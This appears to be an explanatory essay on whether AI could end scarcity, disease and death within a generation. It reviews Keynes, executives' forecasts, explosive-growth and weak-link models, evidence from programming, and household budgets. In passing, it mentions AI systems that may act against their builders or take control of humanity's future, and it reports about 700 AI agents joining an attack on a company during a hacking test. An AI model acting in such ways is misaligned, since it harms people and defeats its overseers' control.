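# Could AI make people alive today the last generation to suffer scarcity, disease and death?

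## What the claim says and where it comes from

The last-generation claim is that technology could remove most of the hardships of human life within the lifetime of people now alive. These hardships are want, toil, disease, ageing, death, and physical and mental suffering. Every past generation faced all of them, and most people have assumed they are permanent. Together they make up the human condition in the narrow sense relevant to this debate. Writers made versions of the claim long before anyone could build a machine to attempt it. More recently, the heads of large AI companies have made it too, often giving dates.

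The claim can come true in two ways. In the first, people overcome scarcity, disease and death, and their descendants live without them. In the second, AI either wipes out humanity, leaving nobody to go hungry or fall ill, or takes control of humanity's future, leaving people no say in it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written a long essay on each possibility. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a world in which everything goes right. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) covers the dangers, including AI systems that act against the people who built them. Amodei thinks humanity's odds are good if it acts "decisively and carefully", and he rejects the argument that disaster is inevitable, but he treats the second outcome as a real possibility.

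### The terms

Most recent versions of the claim depend on powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds leading human experts at nearly all work a person can do on a computer. Amodei defines it more strictly, as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works alone on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Superintelligence is more capable still, far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

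None of these definitions requires the AI to have a body. Amodei's system can direct robots and laboratory equipment, and might design better ones, but something still has to pick fruit, lay pipes and turn patients over in bed. Much human toil is physical work like this, so the claim depends on capable robots about as much as on the AI.

"Post-scarcity" has a weak sense and a strong one, and writers switch between them. In the weak sense, society meets everyone's basic needs with little labour. In the strong sense, nearly all goods are available to everyone almost free. But higher productivity cannot make everything abundant. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes economists' usual reservation that AI may make knowledge, design and analysis very cheap, but physical resources, land, energy and human time stay limited. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* adds positional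 goods, which people value because others lack them, such as tickets to the hottest event of the year. Taken literally, strong post-scarcity looks out of reach even with superintelligence. The last-generation claim does not need it, since someone with enough food, a decent home and a good doctor is not in want merely because a neighbour has a better view.

### From Keynes to Bostrom

The best-known precursor of the claim is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, an essay the British economist John Maynard Keynes published in 1930, as the Great Depression set in. Keynes asked his readers to look past the slump. He wrote that the ordinary person's standard of living had hardly changed for some four thousand years before 1700, with the best periods at most twice as good as others. Then capital began to accumulate at compound interest, inventions multiplied, and living standards in Europe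 and the United States rose about fourfold despite a much larger population. Keynes predicted that the same forces would make the standard of life in "progressive countries" between four and eight times as high in a hundred years. If there were no important wars and no important growth in population, the "economic problem", meaning the struggle for subsistence, would be solved or at least within sight of solution.

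Keynes answered the objection that people always want more by distinguishing absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, from relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. He conceded that the relative needs may be insatiable, but his forecast was about the absolute ones, which puts him close to the weak sense of post-scarcity.

A rise of four to eight times in a century is growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. That looks modest now, but it was a bold prediction in 1930. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren—90 Years Later*, judges it "very much in the right ballpark" and finds the rich countries on track to reach or exceed it by 2030, even though both of Keynes's provisos failed. The Second World War began within a decade, and the world's population has roughly quadrupled since he wrote.

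Keynes has a worse reputation on working hours, which he only partly deserves. He wrote that in an age of plenty, people bred to strive would still want some work, and that "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" might be a way of sharing out what remained. He gave no date for this suggestion, but people often treat it as a forecast that his grandchildren would work 15 hours a week. He did clearly expect much more leisure than people have taken. According to The Economist, average weekly hours in the rich world fell from more than 60 in the late nineteenth century to fewer than 40 today. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* dates the end of the decline to the 1980s and argues that the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then.

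Growth came roughly when Keynes predicted, but much of what he thought would follow from it did not happen. This matters for the AI version of the argument, which often infers how people will live directly from a forecast of output. Keynes's forecast also covered only the countries that were already ahead economically. Amodei puts yearly output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about $75,000 in the United States.

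Keynes had dealt with want and toil. Later writers gave the idea a different politics and extended it to suffering, ageing and death. The American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued in the essays of *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971) that automation had already made abundance possible, and that hierarchy and capitalist property kept scarcity going. Keynes had thought compound interest would produce most of the abundance if people were patient, so the two disagreed about whether it would spread without political struggle. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), by the philosopher David Pearce, proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering. *The Last Mortal Generation* (1999), by the Australian writer Damien Broderick, dealt with ageing and death, and its title comes closest to the present claim.

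Broderick's forecast is hard to check. Many people who were alive in 1999 have decades left to live, so nobody can yet call the book wrong, and a claim about the lifetime of people now living can take most of a century to disprove. A stricter test counts a generation as about 30 years, which would require the changes to come by the mid-2050s.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career at Oxford, has written on both readings. His *Superintelligence* (2014) is largely about how such AI could end badly for humanity. *Deep Utopia* (2024) supposes that AI goes well, and goes beyond a post-scarcity world to consider a "post-instrumental" one, in which no practical purpose requires human effort.

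### What company leaders have promised

Elon Musk told journalists at the White House on 29 September 2026 that by far the most likely result of advanced AI was an age of abundance with "universal high income" (Kanchwala, 2026, *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*). The phrase plays on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone that is large enough to live on. Musk had used the phrase in 2023 without explaining how the two differ. Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk*, takes it to mean that AI and robots would produce so much that the economy could give everyone a much higher standard of living. According to Hilotin, this would first require far more capable AI, cheap and reliable humanoid robots, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing power.

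Musk also said that jobs would change, as they always have, and that demand for workers was strong. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his forecast. If robots can give everyone in the world better medical care than billionaires now get, it is unclear what most workers would be needed for. And if people keep well-paid jobs, "universal high income" just means high wages. He may mean that people will keep their jobs during the transition and receive the income afterwards, but that leaves open who would pay it.

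Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has been more willing to give dates. PC Gamer's *In a mere decade 'everyone on Earth will be capable of accomplishing* reports his suggestion, from early 2025, that within ten years anyone alive could accomplish more than the most impactful person can today. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", while granting that people still died of disease and that robots were not yet walking the streets. In the excerpts in ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), he predicted that systems that work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, that robots that do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027, and that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. The first prediction, which was much the easiest of the three, has held up, at least in mathematics, if Amodei is right that models had begun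 to make progress on unsolved problems by January 2026.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within about a decade. Amodei expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He hopes today's children will grow up to hear of disease in general the way people now hear of scurvy. He also thinks most people now alive may be able to live as long as they want, though he adds that biology may not allow it. This is the closest any company head has come to making the full last-generation claim.

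All four men have a financial or professional stake in these forecasts. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis run companies whose value depends on what investors expect AI to do, and Musk's company Tesla is developing the kind of humanoid robot his forecast requires. Even the sympathetic, pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) described many of his statements as closer to sales pitches than to attempts to think about the future. Warnings have drawn suspicion too, with Quartz describing Amodei's essay on risk as coming from a podium built out of venture capital. Amodei said Anthropic had seldom talked about AI's benefits partly for fear of sounding like propagandists.

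The forecasts may still be right. Keynes and Bookchin had no financial stake in AI and reached some of the same conclusions about abundance, and people inside the laboratories see new systems before anyone else. But the four executives are in the same business, so their agreement doesn't count as four independent pieces of evidence, especially about speed, where optimism is most profitable.

### How capable AI is now

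In January 2026, Amodei wrote that some of the strongest engineers he knew were handing almost all their coding to AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put AI's share of the programming behind Anthropic's products at 90%, and the company's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) later reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. Control of AI has not kept pace with its abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. Amodei thought in January that it could be one to two years away, or considerably further. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that AI would reach human level around 2029 (Fortune, 2026). *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek,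 2024) cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who said in 2023 that it would take 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence", and surveys from the 2010s in which the median researcher expected it only after 2050. Many estimates have shortened since those surveys. The economist Daron Acemoglu, however, expects AI to add only about 1% to the economy by 2035, as Kanchwala reports. The early dates would leave more than 25 years for everything else the claim requires, while the late ones would bring powerful AI when the 30 years are nearly up or already over.

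### The five conditions

Powerful AI would not be enough by itself. For the hopeful reading to come true, five things have to happen:

1. Output rises enough to supply everyone, in physical goods and services as well as in software.
2. The gains reach nearly everyone, including people who no longer earn wages and people in poor countries.
3. Medicine defeats disease and ageing.
4. People find ways to relieve suffering that has other causes, such as war, cruelty or loneliness.
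5. Humanity survives and stays in control of its own future.

The first four can fail separately. In a mild example, output in rich countries has grown over the past forty years, but the gains have gone disproportionately to a few people. A wealthy and healthy population can also still be miserable or at war. A failure of the fifth could undo all the others.

Amodei's confidence in them varies widely and is highest for medicine. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI, and is hopeful but "not confident" about rapid economic growth there. He sees no strong reason to believe that AI favours peace or democracy. He lists several possible ways for people to support themselves once their labour has lost its value, but suspects that nobody has yet thought of the right one.

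A little arithmetic shows how much the number of conditions matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding. If they are independent, so that success or failure in one tells us nothing about the others, the chance that all five hold is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

or about one in three. Five likely things make one unlikely thing. For even odds overall, each condition would need a chance of about 87%.

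The claim is about *most* hardships, so it might count as true even if the outcome falls slightly short. If it requires success on output, distribution and human control, plus at least one of medicine and the relief of other suffering, the chance is about 49%.

Independence is a poor assumption, though, and without it the chance of all five conditions holding could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It would be 80% if the conditions always held or failed together, and zero if each failed in a different fifth of the possible futures, because every future would then have one failure.

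The truth presumably lies somewhere in between, and links between the conditions could raise or lower the overall chance. The same AI would raise output, speed up medical research and offer new ways of relieving other suffering. If those three conditions either all held or all failed, and the remaining two were independent, the overall chance would rise from 33% to 51%. But people may fail to control AI powerful enough to transform the economy. If output fell short only in futures where humanity kept control, and everything else stayed independent, the overall chance would fall to 31%. A serious estimate therefore requires judging how likely each condition is if the earlier ones hold. The hardest chance to estimate is that people keep control of machines capable of doing all the rest.

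## How far AI could multiply what the world produces

The first condition is that output grows fast enough to supply everyone within a generation. An economy that grows 2% a year produces about 1.8 times as much after 30 years. At 10% a year it produces 17 times as much, and at 20% a year 237 times as much. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, which Amodei puts at $2,000 a year, would rise to about $3,600 after 30 years of 2% growth, or $35,000 at 10%. Reaching today's American level of $75,000 would take nearly 13% a year for 30 years. People don't need an American income to be free of want, but 2% growth would leave many of them poor in the 2050s unless rich countries gave away much more than they do now.

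The economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, cars and computers all arrived in that time. Anyone who forecasts 10% or 20% growth has to explain why AI would raise the rate when those technologies didn't.

### Why replacing workers changes growth

The usual explanation starts from a simple equation for total output, Y:

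$$Y = A K^{\alpha} L^{1-\alpha}$$

K is capital, meaning buildings, machines and computers. L is labour. A is productivity, or how much a given amount of capital and labour produces, which depends mostly on technology. The exponent α measures how much capital matters relative to labour, and 0.3 is a reasonable value for a rich country.

People can save part of what they produce and use it to build more capital. They can't build more workers that way, so extra capital has diminishing returns. If α is 0.3, doubling K while L stays fixed raises output by only 23%, because 2 to the power 0.3 is 1.23. The next doubling takes twice as much new capital and raises output by another 23%. Eventually all the saving goes into replacing machines that wear out, and from then on output per person grows only if A does.

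Now suppose a factory can build a machine that does whatever a worker does. Savings can then buy labor (L) as well as capital (K). Doubling K and L together doubles output, so the diminishing returns disappear. Output can keep growing as fast as people turn savings into machines, even if nobody invents anything new.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, work out how fast that might be. They wrote it at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. On their assumptions, growth passes 30% a year if

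$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where c is the cost of a machine that does one person's work and s is the share of output that people save. They estimate c at about $15,000, from the price of computer chips and a guess that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Society would then need to save about 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate for a Western country.

The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computing the brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, which Erdil and Besiroglu treat as possible, each machine worker would cost $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produced to reach 30% growth. If they saved 20%, the same model gives growth of about 6% a year before accounting for wear on the machines, which could cancel all of it. But the price of a given amount of computing was halving roughly every two and a half years,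 and at that rate it would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, which is a serious omission for a claim about ending physical toil. Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000.

All of this holds A constant. If AI can also do research, A rises too. Research has diminishing returns, because the easy ideas are found first. The estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use implies that doubling research effort eventually raises A by about 25%. Doubling K, L and research effort together would therefore multiply output by about 2.5. Doubling the machines again would take twice as much investment, but people would have about 2.5 times as much to invest, so the next doubling would come sooner. In the equation, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite at a definite date. In a real economy,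 something outside the equation, such as land or energy, would run short first.

There is some historical support for this. For most of history, more food led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more food. Growth gradually accelerated until around 1900, when people in richer countries stopped having more children as their incomes rose. AI would restore the loop, with more output leading to more machines instead of more people. Erdil and Besiroglu consider the model's fit to past growth moderately strong evidence, though they grant that economists dispute how good the data for distant centuries are.

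"Explosive Growth from AI Automation" calls growth "explosive" when world output rises by more than 30% a year. It puts the odds that widespread automation will cause such growth by 2100 at about even. Growth that arrives by then may still come too late for the 30-year version of the last-generation claim.

### Weak links

So far machines have been able to replace all labour. If they can replace only part of it, the rest can become a weak link, meaning a task that stays slow or costly and so limits total output however productive the other tasks become. A small model shows how:

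$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{s}{a} + \dfrac{1-s}{b}}$$

Here s is the share of tasks that machines take over (no longer the saving rate), a is the quantity of each automated task, and b is the quantity of each remaining one. At the start a and b are both 1, so output is 1. If machines take over half the tasks and do them for free, a grows without limit, the term s/a vanishes, and output rises to 1/0.5, or 2. Even an unlimited supply of half the economy's work therefore only doubles output. If the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, b doubles to 2 and output reaches 4.

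Most of the gain comes early. If a rises only to 10, and nobody changes jobs, output is already 1.8. The automated half of the economy sees its share of spending fall from 50% to about 9%, because its products have become so cheap. The economist William Baumol described this pattern, now called Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day, while factories produce far more per worker. As factories push up wages, musicians' pay has to rise too, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Over time the slow-growing sectors take up more of the economy and pull its growth rate down towards their own. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied the idea to AI and suggested that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones notes that a desktop computer gives each of us 100 million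 times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet we are clearly not 100 million times more productive.

How much a weak link limits output depends on how well plentiful tasks can make up for scarce ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for almost none of another. The formula above has an elasticity of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, prefer 0.3. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level when machines do a given share of tasks for free.

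| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, freed workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, freed workers move | Elasticity 0.3, freed workers idle | Elasticity 0.3, freed workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 7.2 | 720 |

The estimates vary so widely that both sides of the debate can find support in them. Erdil and Besiroglu use the hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks to argue that growth could be explosive for a while even if people kept some jobs. That figure assumes that former programmers can all become useful nurses and electricians. Achieving the gain would also take an enormous number of chips. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers.

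Jones and Tonetti get a much smaller number. They calculate that if AI did all the cognitive work that people now do, which they value at a third of the economy, and did it infinitely well, output would rise by 18%. If AI only made software free, output would rise by at most 2% on their preferred range of elasticities, since software is about 2% of the economy. But these calculations hold the rest of the economy fixed, so displaced workers contribute nothing elsewhere. That assumption is reasonable for the first year or two but not for the following thirty.

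Long-run growth depends mainly on whether machines can eventually do every essential task. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as looking after a confused patient with dementia through the night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 5% of tasks always need people, output still reaches a much higher level, but growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

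They also simulate the path to each outcome. In one version, machines across the economy keep improving at the pace typical of American business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person.

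Neither version deserves much trust as a forecast. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly automation spread in the past by asking ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and judge which ones machines were doing in each period, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The fast version also begins with growth of 4.2% a year, well above actual American growth in the 2020s. They present the two versions as extremes, with reality probably between them.

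Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast version is too slow. It predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, on the view that automation will arrive earlier than Jones is willing to consider. This is a blogger's judgement with no rival model behind it, but Jones and Tonetti's framework allows such growth if the last weak links are automated early enough.

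### The assumption that divides the forecasts

The most detailed model on the optimistic side is *GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI. In the model, investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these allow AI to do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Empiricrafting, in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, reported with some disbelief that the default settings produced world economic growth of 23% in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI's researchers wrote that explosive growth now seemed possible in more scenarios than they had expected.

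With 2027 nearly here, 23% looks very unlikely. The figure is probably so high because of how GATE treats investment. The model assumes that an imaginary planner who cares about everyone's future consumption decides how much to spend. In the basic version, the planner can also foresee how AI will develop. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to spend $25 trillion, about half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. Real investors don't know whether AI will pay off, and they spent far less. Users can add uncertainty to the model, which should slow things down. The basic version also doesn't distinguish between manual and cognitive tasks, so it can't show an economy in which AI does cognitive work while people still do manual work.

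Daron Acemoglu expects a much smaller gain. He estimates which tasks current AI can do at a profit over the next ten years and how much firms would save on them. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on his estimate, AI would raise productivity growth by about 0.07 percentage points a year. Most of the tasks he counts as exposed to AI are of low value, or AI can't yet do them reliably. His estimate is sensitive to these judgements. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his choices and arrived at 0.7 points, ten times as much. The OECD, the rich countries' economic research body, estimates that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 points to annual labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. Even an extra 1.3 points a year for 30 years would make output only about 50% larger than it would otherwise have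 been.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view for a different reason. They argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because firms, professions and laws have to change before a new capability is of much use.

These forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much of the economy's work machines will be able to take over completely, and how soon. Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens once AI can flexibly replace people at nearly everything, including research, while Acemoglu asks what something like today's AI will do within ten years. Both could be right, since they are describing AI with different abilities. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. That is much the same explanation,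 because a weak link is work that machines haven't taken over.

Researchers also disagree about the elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that only values below about a third would rule out massive gains from partial automation, and that such values were probably unrealistic. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They differ partly because Erdil and Besiroglu relied on studies of capital and labour across the whole economy, where firms can respond to high wages by automating more. Jones and Tonetti mean the elasticity between individual tasks, which should be lower. Their number seems better for judging what happens while automation is incomplete, though the elasticity no longer matters once automation is complete.

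Governments might also hold growth back. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth for decades, because anyone who broke with it would gain so much. Their best precedent is from England, which banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery from the 1780s to the 1840s, but people smuggled both out anyway. The case is suggestive, though England was trying to keep other countries from using machines that it used itself. A state that feared AI would have a stronger motive to restrict its use at home.

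### What has happened so far

Programming is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers took up AI sooner than almost anyone. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It used Microsoft's records to see when developers adopted AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

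AI that completes lines of code as people type raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by about 40%. The total gain reached 140% with agents that write code alongside the developer, and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of software releases by 30%. Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and approve it. Demirer and colleagues calculate that the pattern fits an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, even lower than Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. An elasticity of 0.25 would cut the gain in Jones and Tonetti's example of free cognitive work from 18% to about 14%.

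Users seem to have gained even less. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four.

This is the most direct evidence for weak links in AI so far, but it has limits. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as they were about to get busy. Demirer and colleagues checked for this in several ways, including a comparison with coding tools that don't use AI, but a randomised trial would be more convincing. They can't measure quality well, and their count of releases treats a minor fix and a major new version alike. They also miss software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. The bottleneck may also be temporary. Simple code completion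 raised releases by only 10%, less than the newer tools did, and AI that could review code reliably would raise them further.

Evidence from firms and national statistics is thinner. Karger and colleagues cite work by Comunale and Manera, which finds that AI raises productivity inside firms and that its effect on whole economies depends heavily on how fast others adopt it. In the United States, total factor productivity, the A in the equation, grew by just under 1% a year in the five years to 2025, compared with Jones and Tonetti's average of 1.2% for American business since 1950. No AI boom is visible in these figures yet. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 percentage points a year, decades after the first business computers.

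In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested whether the economy was nearing a singularity, a point at which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply. If it were, information technology should be replacing other inputs on a large scale, productivity growth should be rising, and owners of capital should be taking a growing share of income. Capital's share had risen, but most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

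More recent figures are similar. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, capital's share of income in American business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, while productivity growth shows no lasting acceleration. These figures are weak evidence for or against a coming explosion in growth. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth accelerates while capital's share stays nearly constant, so a test based on that share could miss a real acceleration. In their slower version, an economy heading for an explosion looks the same for the next 75 years as one heading for stagnation.

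### What forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies or policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public to predict the American economy. Respondents took about eight hours on average. They gave an overall forecast, then one for each of three scenarios of how capable AI would be in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance.

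The median economist expects the economy to grow 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, or 3.5% in the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. For the rapid scenario, people who work on AI said 5.3% and the expert forecasters said 4%. Over 30 years, growth of 3.5% a year would multiply output by 2.8 and growth of 5.3% would multiply it by 4.7, both far below a factor of 17.

The economists mostly reasoned from history, noting that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power and chips to hold growth down. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its survey, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has.

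The survey's low response rate is a weakness. Karger and colleagues contacted nearly 4,900 experts, and fewer than 150 completed it, including only two from the group of very well-known economists. Adjusting for experience and region barely changed the results, but it can't correct for other differences between the people who completed the survey and the 97% who didn't.

Judging by the survey, the two camps also seem to disagree mainly about AI's economic effects. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a breakdown in which nearly all of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy, and only 5.2% from disagreement about how capable AI will be.

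Growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s looks low for a world that has had cheap, reliable replacements for most human work since 2030. It would make the American economy in 2050 about 25% larger than the economists otherwise expect. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, automating about 40% of tasks would produce the same gain even if every displaced worker stayed idle. The economists may be right that law, habit and shortages would hold such machines back for 20 years. They may also have found it hard to accept the scenario's premise, since nothing in the records they reasoned from resembles it.

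## Which goods would become cheap and which would stay scarce

Some prices may collapse while others rise, so a forecast of total output isn't enough to work out what a family could afford. Which prices fall depends mostly on what goes into making each good.

Suppose a table sells for $100, of which $50 goes to the carpenter's wages, $25 to timber, $5 to electricity, $10 to the workshop's rent and $10 to the owner as profit. If a robot takes over the carpentry at almost no cost, the owner can't keep the $50 saved, because rivals with the same robot can win customers by charging $90, then $80, until the price is near $50. Robots may then learn to fell trees and drive lorries. If half the price of timber and electricity is also wages, the table's price falls by another $15, to $35. The same happens further along the supply chain, until the price covers only what no worker makes, such as land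 and ore, plus a return on the machines.

Prices will fall with costs only if firms compete. If one firm holds the patent on a table-making robot, it only has to undercut human carpenters, so it can charge $99 for a table that costs it $40 to make. Few companies can afford to train a leading AI model, so monopoly profit could keep some prices high long after the labour cost has gone.

### Light and housing

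Light has already become nearly free. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1994) estimated its price back to Babylonian times, measuring the light itself instead of the candles or lamps people bought. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his figures for how long people had to work to earn 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what an old 60-watt bulb gives off in 70 minutes. In the Stone Age it took 58 hours, mostly spent gathering wood. By 1800 it took 5.4 hours, by 1900 about 13 minutes, and by 1992 less than half a second.

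Better bulbs explain only part of the later fall. An electric bulb of 1883 produced 2.6 lumens per watt, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced 68, or 26 times as much. But the work needed to buy the same amount of light fell about 1,800-fold between 1900 and 1992, so most of the rest must have come from cheaper power and higher wages.

Conventional price indexes missed nearly all of this. Nordhaus found that they had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, and so understated growth in output. Similarly, if AI made medical or legal advice almost free, official growth figures might barely reflect it, which is one reason to be careful with forecasts and tests that rely on them.

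Still, cheap light did not end scarcity. A family that spent 3% of its income on candles could save at most that 3%, though it could also read after dark.

House prices, by contrast, have risen. *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) traced them in 14 rich countries from 1870. After inflation, they hardly rose until the middle of the twentieth century, then climbed steeply. Rising land prices accounted for about 80% of the post-war increase. Robots might end Baumol's cost disease in construction, but they can't make more land within walking distance of central London.

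Land could become less of a constraint. Knoll and colleagues think that railways and steamships helped to hold prices down before the war by opening up new land, and self-driving cars might have the same effect. People without jobs would also have less reason to pay for a short commute. But much of the scarcity comes from planning rules, and homeowners who want prices to stay high could still vote to keep those rules.

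### What would be left of a household budget

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). About $12,400 of that went on pensions, personal insurance and gifts of money, which leaves roughly $69,500 of purchases. The table sorts these purchases by what seems most likely to keep their prices up. The sorting is a rough judgement, since the survey's categories weren't designed for it.

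| What mainly sets the price | Items | Spending in 2025 | Share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour that AI and robots might replace | Meals out, healthcare, cars and their upkeep, public transport, entertainment, clothes, furniture, household services and supplies, personal care, reading, alcohol, tobacco, miscellaneous | $36,400 | 52% |
| Land or energy | Owned and rented homes, groceries, utilities, petrol | $30,200 | 43% |
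| Position relative to other people | Education, hotels and holiday homes | $2,900 | 4% |

If everything in the top row were free, the household would still need about $33,100 a year to buy the rest, or 48% of what its purchases cost now. Its spending would go about twice as far, which would be a large gain but far short of making nearly everything almost free.

The estimate depends heavily on how goods are sorted. Much of the price of groceries pays for processing, transport and shop staff. If groceries became free too, 38% of the budget would remain. If half the cost of homes is for building and upkeep, and robots also did that work for free, the figure would fall to about 27%. Treating the top row as free may also be too optimistic, because making a car takes a lot of metal and energy however few people build it.

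Poor households might still struggle. The poorest fifth spent an average of $37,935 in 2025 on a pre-tax income of $18,125, presumably by borrowing or drawing on savings. If they split their spending the way everyone else does, free labour would cut it to about $21,100, which is still more than their income. But they spend a larger share on rent and food, so their spending would probably fall by less. The calculation also assumes they keep their current income.

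Another problem is that the average household would have $36,400 a year to spare, and many would spend some of it trying to get a better home. If the number of homes in good places stayed the same and every household put all its savings into bidding for them, the cost of housing would roughly triple and landowners would collect the entire gain from AI. This is an extreme case, since people would want other things and builders can build upwards. But even a smaller rise in housing costs would leave the household worse off than the table suggests.

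In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished the material economy, where more output means more for everyone, from the positional economy, where one person's gain is another's loss. A degree helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants don't have one. If everyone gets a degree, employers ask for a second one, and students spend more years studying without improving their chances. Hirsch expected people to spend more of their income on positional goods as material goods became cheaper. Keynes had similarly thought that relative needs might be insatiable.

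The 4% in the table therefore understates how much people pay for position. Part of the price of a designer coat or a home in a fashionable district is a payment for exclusivity, which household surveys can't separate from spending on warmth and shelter. Going without a positional good usually isn't hardship. It is more serious when people need the good to get something basic, as when they need a home in a particular area to send their children to a decent school.

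### The price of intelligence and of energy

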